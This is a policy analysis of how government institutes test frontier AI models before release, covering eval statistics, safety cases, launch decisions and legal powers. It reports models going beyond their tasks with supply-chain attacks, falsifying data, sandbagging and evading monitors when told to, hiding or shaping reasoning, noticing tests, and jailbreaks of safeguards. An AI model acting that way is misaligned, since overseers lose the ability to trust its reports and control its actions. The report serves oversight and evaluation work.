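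| It won't do this | No misconduct in many runs | The test situations match real ones, and the model behaves the same way in both |
| It is safe to release | Acceptable results for every serious danger | Nobody has overlooked a danger, the safeguards will last, and the remaining risk is worth taking |

A confirmed success also shows that a model was able to do a task, even if it fails in later runs. When a model has only failed, a single later success can overturn the conclusion that it can't do the task, however many times it has failed.

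### What ten runs can support

On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, the earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and the newer one in 6 of 10. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit such a count reasonably well. By Wilson's method, which suits small samples, the 95% interval is about 11% to 60% for the earlier checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the newer one.

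These intervals are very wide, but their width hardly weakens the claim that the model can carry out the attack. Even at an 11% success rate, someone making ten independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

The width of the intervals matters much more for the claim that the newer checkpoint is better. The intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't rule out a real difference. Together, the checkpoints succeeded in 9 of 20 runs. If they were equally good, chance alone would split those nine successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time. These 20 runs by themselves are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better, though its success on a second range also suggests that it is.

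Testers would need about 40 runs of each of the two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so all 80 runs would cost about $6,800. For a model at that price, time would probably be a bigger obstacle than money.

Running a test more times wouldn't correct an unfair comparison between models. US AISI and UK AISI warned in their report on o1 that their agent software might suit some models better than others. They also gave each model the same number of attempts and messages, mostly without adjusting for what those cost. Testers can at least remove some of the noise by giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends. Its software package, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15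 samples, so ten runs on a range would be below that minimum.

Interpreting failures takes even larger samples. If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could be as high as 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). The usual textbook formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero here. Bringing the bound down to 5% takes 59 failures in a row. Testers looking for rare faults have the same problem. If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in 100 runs.

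### Many runs of the same task

All these figures are for one task under fixed conditions. Repeating the task makes them more precise but reveals little about how the model would do on a different task.

The American hacking test of o1 shows how large the effect can be. The model made ten attempts at each of 40 puzzles and succeeded in 35% of the 400 attempts. If every attempt were separate evidence of its general hacking ability, the standard error would be only 2.4 percentage points. But o1 solved just 18 of the puzzles at least once, so it must have succeeded in about 78% of its attempts at those. Results varied far more between puzzles than between attempts at the same puzzle. A standard error based on the spread across puzzles, which is the kind the two institutes used, is between about 6 and 7.5 points, roughly three times as large.

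With *T* tasks and *R* runs of each, the squared standard error is approximately:

*B/T + W/(T × R)*

*B* is the variance between tasks, and *W* is the variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs of each task shrink only the *W* term. Once that term is small, testers can learn more about the model's general ability only by adding tasks.

NIST's *New Report*, which introduces statistical guidance from February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

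NIST also found that a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one of word problems about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question fairly consistently, but some of those questions were much harder than others. The fallacy questions differed less in difficulty, and the answers to each one varied more. To measure the average score more precisely, repeated runs would therefore help more on the fallacy questions, and new questions would help more on the table problems.

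Cyber ranges take so much work to build that a test may include only a few. When the UK institute tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported results from two. Another hundred runs on one of them, The Last Ones, would have measured the model's success rate on that network quite precisely, but would have provided almost no evidence of how it would perform on a network with different weaknesses.

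### What better statistics add

The UK institute has published *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a method for data arranged in layers, with runs inside tasks and tasks inside subject areas. It estimates all the layers together and uses results in one area to inform the estimates for another. This is called partial pooling, and it is most useful when there are fewer than about 20 results per test.

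Suppose a model solves all five of the cryptography tasks it tries, but only 60% of tasks overall. The cryptography results alone suggest a success rate of 100%, which is hard to believe from five tasks. Partial pooling moves the estimate towards 60%. If the overall result has the same weight as ten attempts, the new estimate is (5 + 6)/(5 + 10), or 73%. If the model had solved 50 out of 50 cryptography tasks, the estimate would be 93%, because the cryptography results would count for much more. In practice, analysts estimate the weight from how much results differ between subject areas.

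HiBayES also gives a probability for each possible success rate, which helps when a result is close to a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a rule that treats a score of 25% on some test as a cause for concern, and ask whether 24.9% would then be harmless and 25.1% risky. With small samples, scores much further from the threshold are also hard to classify. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, a model that succeeds in 2 of 10 runs has a 46% chance of a true success rate above 25%, and one that succeeds in 3 of 10 has a 71% chance. A developer that looked only at the scores of 20% and 30% would put the first model safely below the threshold and the second above it.

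The institute's tool for ending tests early, optstop, tracks the interval around each estimate and stops sampling once the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that this cut the number of planned runs on public benchmarks by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool requires more data before it stops, because one rare success may be what the testers are looking for. The savings may be smaller when testers plan only a few runs, as they usually do on the ranges.

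Both tools apply only to the tasks in the test. They can show how uncertain a result is and help testers avoid wasting runs, but no statistical method can correct for a dangerous skill that none of the tasks covers.

### The argument that a model can't do something

For years, developers mostly relied on the argument, often unstated, that their models were safe because they weren't capable enough to cause serious harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), from the UK institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, set out this argument for cyber-attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They reason that if a model fails easier stand-in tasks, even when skilled testers try hard to make it succeed, it can't do the dangerous task itself.

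The template builds the argument in stages:

1. Experts list the ways in which a model could contribute to a serious attack, each with a type of attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person with a technical background but no security training who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. They select the easiest of these, since a model that can't help with the easiest is unlikely to help with the rest.
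3. Testers choose stand-in tasks that need the same skills. In the example, these are two sets of hacking exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
4. They measure how well people of different skill levels do on the exercises without the model, and set a threshold. In the example, the model must not raise the untrained person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
5. They test the model, alone or with a person, and gather evidence that they have drawn out as much of its ability as the attacker could.

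If the result is below the threshold, the conclusion follows from the earlier steps. Goemans and colleagues also identify the points where the argument could fail, which they call "defeaters".

The experts' list of attacks may be incomplete. They may not know of some existing methods because governments keep them secret, and they can't list a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For new kinds, the template relies on the developer to monitor how people use the model and to withdraw it in an emergency. But harm could spread faster than the developer reacts, and shutting down a successful product is expensive.

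The use of stand-in tasks gives other reasons to doubt conclusions drawn from a test. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on. Scoring each skill separately can also miss what the model could do by combining several.

The argument that a model which fails easier tasks will also fail harder ones assumes that tasks people find easy are also easy for models. When NIST analysed 22 models' answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty ratings and how hard the questions were for models. The ratings may have been poor even for people, and the finding may not carry over to hacking exercises. Still, if models fail some easy tasks and pass some hard ones, failure on the easy ones is weaker evidence than the argument requires.

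The elicitation step can fail too. A state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws, and other attackers might know techniques they have kept secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for this. In 2024, they also thought models were very unlikely to be able to deliberately underperform for strategic reasons. That assumption now looks much less secure. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately underperform without being detected when instructed to, although this doesn't show that it would do so unprompted.

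Finally, the template treats every claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities instead. This would make the weakness of a long argument easier to see. If a conclusion depends on five independent premises and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is 59%.

The strongest models are now too capable at cyber-attacks for a developer to argue that they lack the ability to cause harm. The example threshold for that argument is the apprentice level, and Mythos Preview has succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. A developer can still use the argument for weaker models, or for some abilities other than hacking. Otherwise it has to argue that its safeguards will stop the model from causing harm, or that the model can be trusted not to. Both are harder to establish by testing, because determined testers have got past most of the safeguards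 they have attacked, and good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

### From "won't" to "safe to release"

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it. A propensity test tries to measure this, but its confidence interval covers only random variation in sampling from the situations the testers wrote. Nobody has a list of all the situations a model will meet, so testers can't draw a representative sample of them. The interval therefore leaves out error from differences between the test situations and those the model will meet, which may be the largest source of error. It also leaves out any effect of the model recognizing that it is being tested.

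The claim that a model is safe to release needs still more support. Goemans and colleagues present their cyber argument as one branch of a larger case, with other branches for biological weapons, loss of control and any other major danger. The full case would have to show that the list of dangers is complete and that individually acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable total. Deciding how much risk is acceptable also means weighing it against the model's benefits, which is a value judgement that testing cannot settle.

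Safety engineers in other industries have a narrower task. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), their safety cases cover a given use in a given operating environment, and engineers keep them up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service. The practice began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Unlike a reactor, a general-purpose model has no single purpose or fixed site, and its developer may know little about the software that customers will connect it to. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case based on inability, but warns that such a case might not be sufficient or sound for near-term systems.

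### What changes after release

A test result can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that a more sophisticated approach would include retesting a model when its developer adds tools such as web search, lets it take in longer documents or allows customers to fine-tune it. It would also include retesting when outsiders release better agent software or discover new ways to draw out a model's abilities. Developers and customers do these things all the time, so following this approach strictly would mean almost continuous testing.

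The software around a model can substantially affect its test results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Testers can't predict the size of the gap from one format. A model that scores well in a chat could therefore do noticeably better or worse as an agent. Testers may also never have tried a safeguard with the permissions and connected programs that a particular customer gives the model.

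Longer runs also raise a model's measured ability, as the UK institute's tests with larger token budgets showed. Falling prices have a similar effect, because the same money buys more attempts. Suppose a model completes an attack in 10% of independent attempts and an attacker can afford only one. If the price falls to a tenth, the attacker can afford ten, and the chance of at least one success rises to 65%.

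Fine-tuning can change the model itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, warned in *Under the radar?* (2024) that even small changes by a customer, including fine-tuning, can have unpredictable effects and override built-in safety features. A developer that runs its own model can screen the training examples or refuse to offer fine-tuning, but it can do neither once it has released the weights openly.

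A fault that is too rare for testers to find may still occur often once many people use the model. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, testers who run 1,000 conversations have a 99% chance of missing it, but it would occur about ten times a day on a service with a million daily conversations. Some people will also search for such faults deliberately.

A pre-release result may overstate the risk, because after release developers repair weaknesses that users report, and network owners can fix the flaws that a model would exploit. Nobody can tell from the result itself whether it does.

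### Whether the tests give false assurance

Critics worry that a government test can make a model look safer than the evidence allows. Much of the support comes from a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing firms, universities and civil society groups in early 2024. Thirteen said that evaluations can show a model is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe. Many also found it hard to say what a score meant for the real world. If a model does better on a test of weapons knowledge, for example, nobody knows how much more likely an attack becomes.

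The interviewees disagreed about whether this could be fixed. One called it "an intractable problem" to list everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose model. Another thought it was a mistake to test for general safety at all, and suggested following aviation, where regulators certify each type of aircraft separately. AI testers could likewise assess a model for one use at a time. That would make the results easier to interpret, but it would work poorly for the dangers governments worry about most, because someone planning an attack won't keep to the approved use.

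The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that evaluations are useful but not sufficient on their own, and need to be combined with incident reporting and monitoring after release. Of three possible uses, it judged exploring risks the most workable at the time, followed by investigating a particular model or company, and then deciding whether a model may go on sale.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that current tests often fail to anticipate how models perform in real use, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. More than 100 experts prepared the report, with the support of over 30 countries and international bodies. One passage calls pre-deployment evaluations "inadequate", but it concerns the reliability of AI agents and problems such as outdated information, which may appear only in real use. It does not assess tests for hacking or weapons.

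Tests can also raise false alarms as well as miss real dangers. A model that saw the test questions during training could cause a false alarm, which would be harmful if it delayed a useful product.

The US and UK institutes have conceded most of this. UK AISI describes an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" and advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI called their results a "partial assessment" and wrote that many other factors affect how large and how likely the risks are. They thought longer tests, with more resources and some monitoring of the model in use, would lead to clearer conclusions. The UK institute also coordinated the interim version of the first international safety report in 2024, so testers and critics largely agree on the science.

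This is a good answer to anyone who accuses the institutes of exaggerating. Some of their most important findings have also been alarming, and the critics' own distinction supports these findings, because a test that can't prove Mythos Preview is safe can still show that it can take over a simulated company network.

It does much less to address the worry about how other people use the results. Anthropic cited government testers when it reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 before launch, and a British minister told MPs that the institute had evaluated "all the core frontier models" from three companies' recent ranges. Both statements may be accurate, but people could easily take them as a sign of official approval, and neither gives any idea of what the tests might have missed.

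Readers learn little about a test's limits from a general disclaimer, because the same wording fits a thorough test and a hurried one. They would learn more if the institutes stated the limits next to each reassuring result, including the number of runs, the highest failure rate the result can't rule out, and the tools and budget the model had. The o1 report did some of this. The UK institute said in 2024 that it drafts its methods and expected headline claims before it receives a model, and that it aims eventually to define in advance which results would cross a threshold. Publishing those plans afterwards, with the dangerous details removed, would let outsiders check whether a test that found no problem had a realistic chance of finding one.

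## How results enter the decision to launch

In Britain and the United States, developers normally decide when to release their models, and they consider a government institute's findings as part of the evidence. The US government intervened in two releases in June 2026, once with an order and once with a request, but no published test result explains either intervention.

### What happens to a finding

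An institute first reports its findings to the developer in private. The developer's options then depend on whether the problem lies in the safeguards, the model's abilities or its behaviour.

A gap in the safeguards is usually the easiest finding to act on. The testers hand over the prompts that worked, the developer reproduces the attack and changes a filter, and the testers try again if they have time. They can easily lose the chance to retest, as the UK institute did with GPT-5.5.

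A dangerous ability is hard to remove from a trained model. The developer can instead put the model in a higher risk class, which calls for stronger protections, or offer it to fewer people.

Bad behaviour in a simulation may be the hardest finding to deal with, because retraining takes time and the developer can reasonably ask whether the model would do the same outside the simulation. The developer may then release the model with extra monitoring and describe the result in the system card.

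At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership on whether the safeguards are sufficient for launch, and the leadership decides. For GPT-6 Astra, both relied on an internal report. OpenAI published only a summary in the system card, because the full version could help attackers. Outsiders can therefore read some of the UK institute's findings, but they can't tell how much those findings influenced the decision.

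### Whether a government result is binding

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level of cyber ability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a broad goal. Neither condition depends on who ran the test, so a government result can count as evidence. But OpenAI judges whether the model meets either condition and whether its safeguards are good enough.

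Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has required Astra models to pass its own "blocking" alignment evaluations before its staff can use them widely as coding agents. The company does not describe any government test that can block a model in this way.

In June 2026, Anthropic promised to give US officials expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with the testers. It also promised to share new safeguards for independent testing when someone finds a significant jailbreak. It didn't promise to wait for the results or act on them, although it wants the law to set common rules for all frontier developers.

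Google DeepMind's arrangement with the US centre is also voluntary, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. An unfavourable government result does not automatically affect a launch under any of these commitments.

### GPT-6 Astra before its launch

OpenAI was already tightening its controls when it began to suspect that Astra might be unusually dangerous. In July 2026, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.

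On 7 August, OpenAI warned that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet its new rules. These included encrypting checkpoints and monitoring all of Astra's tool use, with staff on call to stop a task. OpenAI also delayed its largest training run for future versions until 28 August.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. It cited benchmarks and tests by its own experts. In one test with 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. The announcement names no government institute, and the only outside tests of hacking ability in the system card that followed are by Irregular, a private company. The public case for the classification therefore rests on evidence from OpenAI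 and Irregular.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days.

Most customers don't get the model's full hacking ability. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack under the standard protections, compared with 92% for customers in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. For requests to simulate attacks on the customer's own systems, the rate was 7.4% under the standard protections and 76.9% in Daybreak Blue. OpenAI initially gave this greater access to only a small group of testers.

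Several private organisations tested Astra before the launch. Four red-teaming firms attacked its safeguards and received feedback on which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden help while leaving the model able to do the task. SecureBio found that Astra, with its safeguards in place, refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also blocked about 5% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

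### What the UK institute found and what OpenAI concluded

The Astra system card has two passages on tests by the UK institute and none on tests by the US centre. The centre may still have tested the model and shared its results privately.

| Question | What the UK institute reported in the card | What OpenAI concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Does Astra stay within its task? | Malicious actions, such as supply-chain attacks, in 60 of 499 simulated runs, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly excluded the internet | It is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol |
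| Can people monitor it? | It has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute didn't test whether it does | It is harder to monitor than Sol, but more likely to respect restrictions |
| How dangerous is its hacking ability? | No result | Critical |
| Do the safeguards prevent misuse? | No result | They reduce the risk enough for release |

The institute also found no unprompted sabotage of safety research.

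OpenAI based its claim that Astra is better aligned mainly on its own tests. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target that was off limits. Sol seriously attacked that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the test covered only two kinds of planted target.

In the institute's test of whether Astra stays within its task, however, Astra completed supply-chain attacks far more often than Sol. The system card gives no figure for Sol on that test, and the institute published the comparison only on 28 September, 25 days after the launch, so OpenAI may not have had the comparison when it decided to launch.

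OpenAI relied heavily on the claim that Astra is better aligned when it decided to release the model. The company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor, but said it was confident enough to release the model because Astra adhered to restrictions more closely. The institute had found a situation in which that advantage seems to disappear.

In its monitoring tests, the institute examined whether Astra's written reasoning would reveal what it was doing. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve half of those that take a person under 4 minutes. Astra also followed instructions about the style or content of its written reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48%.

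These results don't show that Astra hides anything on its own. The institute warned that the maths figure might be too high if the model had seen similar problems in training. It had limited time and couldn't finish testing how well Astra can be monitored when it works as an agent, which would have been closer to real use. OpenAI tested evasion directly and found that Astra could sometimes escape its monitors when told to.

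The institute also reported that up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing in long simulated hacking runs. Customers and outside testers normally see these summaries, and the institute planned to use them to monitor its own cyber tests. OpenAI reports no fix in the card, although it looks as if it could have fixed the problem fairly quickly.

Apollo Research was also cautious. It had three days to test Astra and could see its reasoning for only two of them. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore didn't regard its low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction.

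OpenAI faced the same difficulty in its simulation of internal programming work, where Astra suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of cases. When the company excluded every case in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it can't detect suspicion that a model doesn't voice.

### System cards as a record of government tests

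What a card includes about government testing varies a good deal, even between cards from the same company.

| System card | Government tests it reports include | An important limitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | US and UK cyber tests, and UK attacks on the safeguards | The UK institute couldn't check the final fix |
| GPT-5.6 | UK attacks on the safeguards, which succeeded in every round | The institute expected to find similar attacks |
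| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | UK cyber tests | The institute used early checkpoints |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK tests of behaviour and monitoring | No government test of hacking ability or safeguards |

Astra is the best at hacking of OpenAI's three models, yet its card is the only one that doesn't describe a government attempt to break the safeguards, which is worrying. The institutes had broken OpenAI's safeguards in earlier rounds, so a failed attempt on Astra would have been much more convincing evidence that its safeguards work than a success rate on OpenAI's own tests. The institutes may have tried without either side publishing the result.

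A summary can also omit a finding that appears in the full card. On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed seven facts as the most important about Astra's safety, including that Astra is better aligned than Sol. The list omitted that the UK institute had seen Astra attack outside targets, which readers could learn only from the full card.

OpenAI changed the card several times after the launch. On 9 September it added that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. But the card's list of changes up to 29 September includes no update to the UK institute's findings, though the institute had published its comparison with Sol the day before.

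OpenAI doesn't state who approved the wording of the UK passages, but they include warnings that a company would have little reason to add on its own, such as a statement that the institute makes no claim about whether people can monitor Astra overall. The public got much less information about the US centre's view of Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic summarised in one sentence of its own without giving test conditions or limitations.

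The first press report of a government score for Astra's hacking ability came on 1 December, almost three months after the launch. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes the UK institute's hardest cyber range. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and Sol failed all of its tests. These results support OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as far more dangerous than Sol. It isn't clear whether the institute had any of these results before the launch.

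### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it only to selected partners. OpenAI later took a less restrictive approach with Astra, selling it widely but limiting its hacking functions.

Astra's release depends on safeguards holding up against anyone who buys access. Restricting the whole model makes the company less dependent on its filters, but it also prevents the public from using the model for harmless purposes, and the company still has to choose its partners well.

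The UK institute's results on its simulated company network were a good reason for caution. But Anthropic also had its own evidence of the model's abilities, and nothing published shows that the institute's results led to the restriction.

Mythos had a clearer effect on policy. By early May, the Trump administration was considering a compulsory review of new models before release, and Tom's Hardware says Mythos prompted this. But the executive order Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

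### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

A week after that order, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners for defensive work.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. The order barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* (2026). It didn't formally require a shutdown for Americans, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the company switched off both models for everyone. In *The Weekly Inference*, the law firm Steptoe warned businesses not to let critical work depend on a single model.

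The order followed the Amazon researchers' report of a narrow way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and no public account attributes the order to a failed government test. Government testers had found no universal jailbreak before the launch. The government didn't publish its full technical reasons at the time, so the best account of the order comes from the company it targeted.

Government testing played a larger part in the model's return. The US centre tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic's repair, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The tests probably contributed to that decision, though Anthropic doesn't describe passing them as a formal condition.

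TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which suggests that officials cared at least as much about who was using the model as about whether its filters worked.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the order the first government intervention that suspended general access to a model. But the order came after the release, so it isn't an example of a pre-deployment test preventing a launch.

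### The delay to GPT-5.6

In the closest known case, OpenAI announced on 26 June that it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. It had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and it limited access to a small group of partners whose details it shared with the government, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to approve access customer by customer.

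OpenAI accepted the delay as a short-term step but argued that this level of government control shouldn't become permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

In early July, the Commerce Department reportedly approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 after more testing by the US centre. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. These details come from an Axios report that cited one person familiar with the matter. Reuters summarised the report but couldn't immediately verify it, and Business Standard carried the Reuters account as *OpenAI gets US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model*.

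If the report is right, a government test helped decide when the public got a frontier model. The test seems to have helped end the delay, but the results of the additional testing can't have prompted the request for a delay, because the request came first. The officials' concerns about national security and what OpenAI had told them about the models more likely explain the request.

The UK institute's results had less visible effect on the timing, since OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks that the institute had reported and went ahead.

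### A launch stopped by the company's own tests

OpenAI has also held back a model without any reported government finding. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

The UK institute published its results on similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, the same day news of the decision came out. OpenAI already knew about some of the institute's work because it had included an earlier result in the system card. That may have made the company take its own findings on the new model more seriously, but no report connects the two.

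No government test is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a launch on its own. It could have happened privately, since an institute might warn a developer about an unannounced model and the developer might postpone it. Neither would have much reason to tell the public, and a delay of a few weeks would look like ordinary engineering work to outsiders.

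## Legal powers, publication and independence

Neither Britain nor the United States legally requires developers to submit unreleased frontier models for testing. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, order its developer to restrict it, and fine a developer that refuses. But these powers mostly take effect once a model is on the European market, so a government test before launch needs the developer's consent in the EU too.

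### Britain

The UK institute is part of a government department, and no Act of Parliament sets out its powers. It can't demand a model, delay a launch or penalise a company that refuses. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Later that year Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Two years later, testing is still voluntary and the institute is still part of the department.

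Some politicians have pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for stricter rules on American developers, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in July that they should judge any compulsion against the access Britain already has. This is a serious argument, because the most Britain could threaten is to keep a model off its own market. An American company might respond by launching in Britain a few weeks late, and the institute would then be testing a model that the rest of the world already had.

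Parliament could instead pass a statute that protects the institute's budget and its right to publish but leaves access voluntary. That would put much less at risk than compelling the companies to give access.

### The United States

The US centre's agreements with developers are voluntary too. Even so, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the three signed in May as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

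The White House nearly went further that month. A draft executive order would have given the National Security Agency, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, CyberScoop reported in May 2026. Trump postponed the order hours before its planned announcement. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* says that his adviser David Sacks talked him out of it in a last-minute call. The postponement surprised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared AI-led attacks on the banking system. The order Trump signed on 2 June set up the voluntary scheme, with up to 30 days of access.

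Officials finished the testing framework for that scheme by early August. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework measures how well a model can hack and that participation is voluntary for developers. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't published it. There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which models the framework covers or how long a test lasts. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether a company that claims to follow the framework has done so.

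The government can still stop a release by other means. It used export controls against Claude Fable 5 in June, three days after the launch. PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had personally raised concerns about the model with White House officials. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests make it hard to trust the administration with this kind of oversight.

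Export controls are a crude tool for this purpose. They govern who may receive a technology, and a developer can't tell from them in advance what test result would get its model restricted. They also make the government's requests harder to refuse. Two weeks after Anthropic had to switch off its models, OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6, presumably with that in mind.

In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, which may lead to more rules. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter covers standards for advanced models and whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

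Press accounts differ on whether developers must already report security incidents. According to a Reuters report of 12 October, published by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the task force said on 9 October that they must. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* describes mandatory reporting as still under consideration after an interview Clayton gave on 17 October. MeriTalk's account seems safer to rely on. In either case, a duty to report incidents would not require developers to submit models for testing.

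### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If they aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer then has to provide access, which can include source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the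 model.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. A company can be fined just for refusing access for an evaluation, which is the main practical difference from Britain and America.

The Commission's powers generally do not apply before release. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and developers do not need the Commission's approval to launch. Some duties start earlier, however. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen during training. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice also agree to report on a model's risks by about the time of its launch. The Commission may therefore know a lot about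 an unreleased model without having a right to test it.

Release here means release in Europe, so the Commission has no clear power over a model on sale only in the United States, even if millions of people already use it there. Models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| Question | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can require a test before release? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, though developers must assess the risks themselves |
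| Who can require a test after release? | Nobody | Nobody, under the current agreements and framework | The Commission |
| Who can stop or restrict a model? | The institute can't | The government, which has used export controls | The Commission, once the model is on the market |
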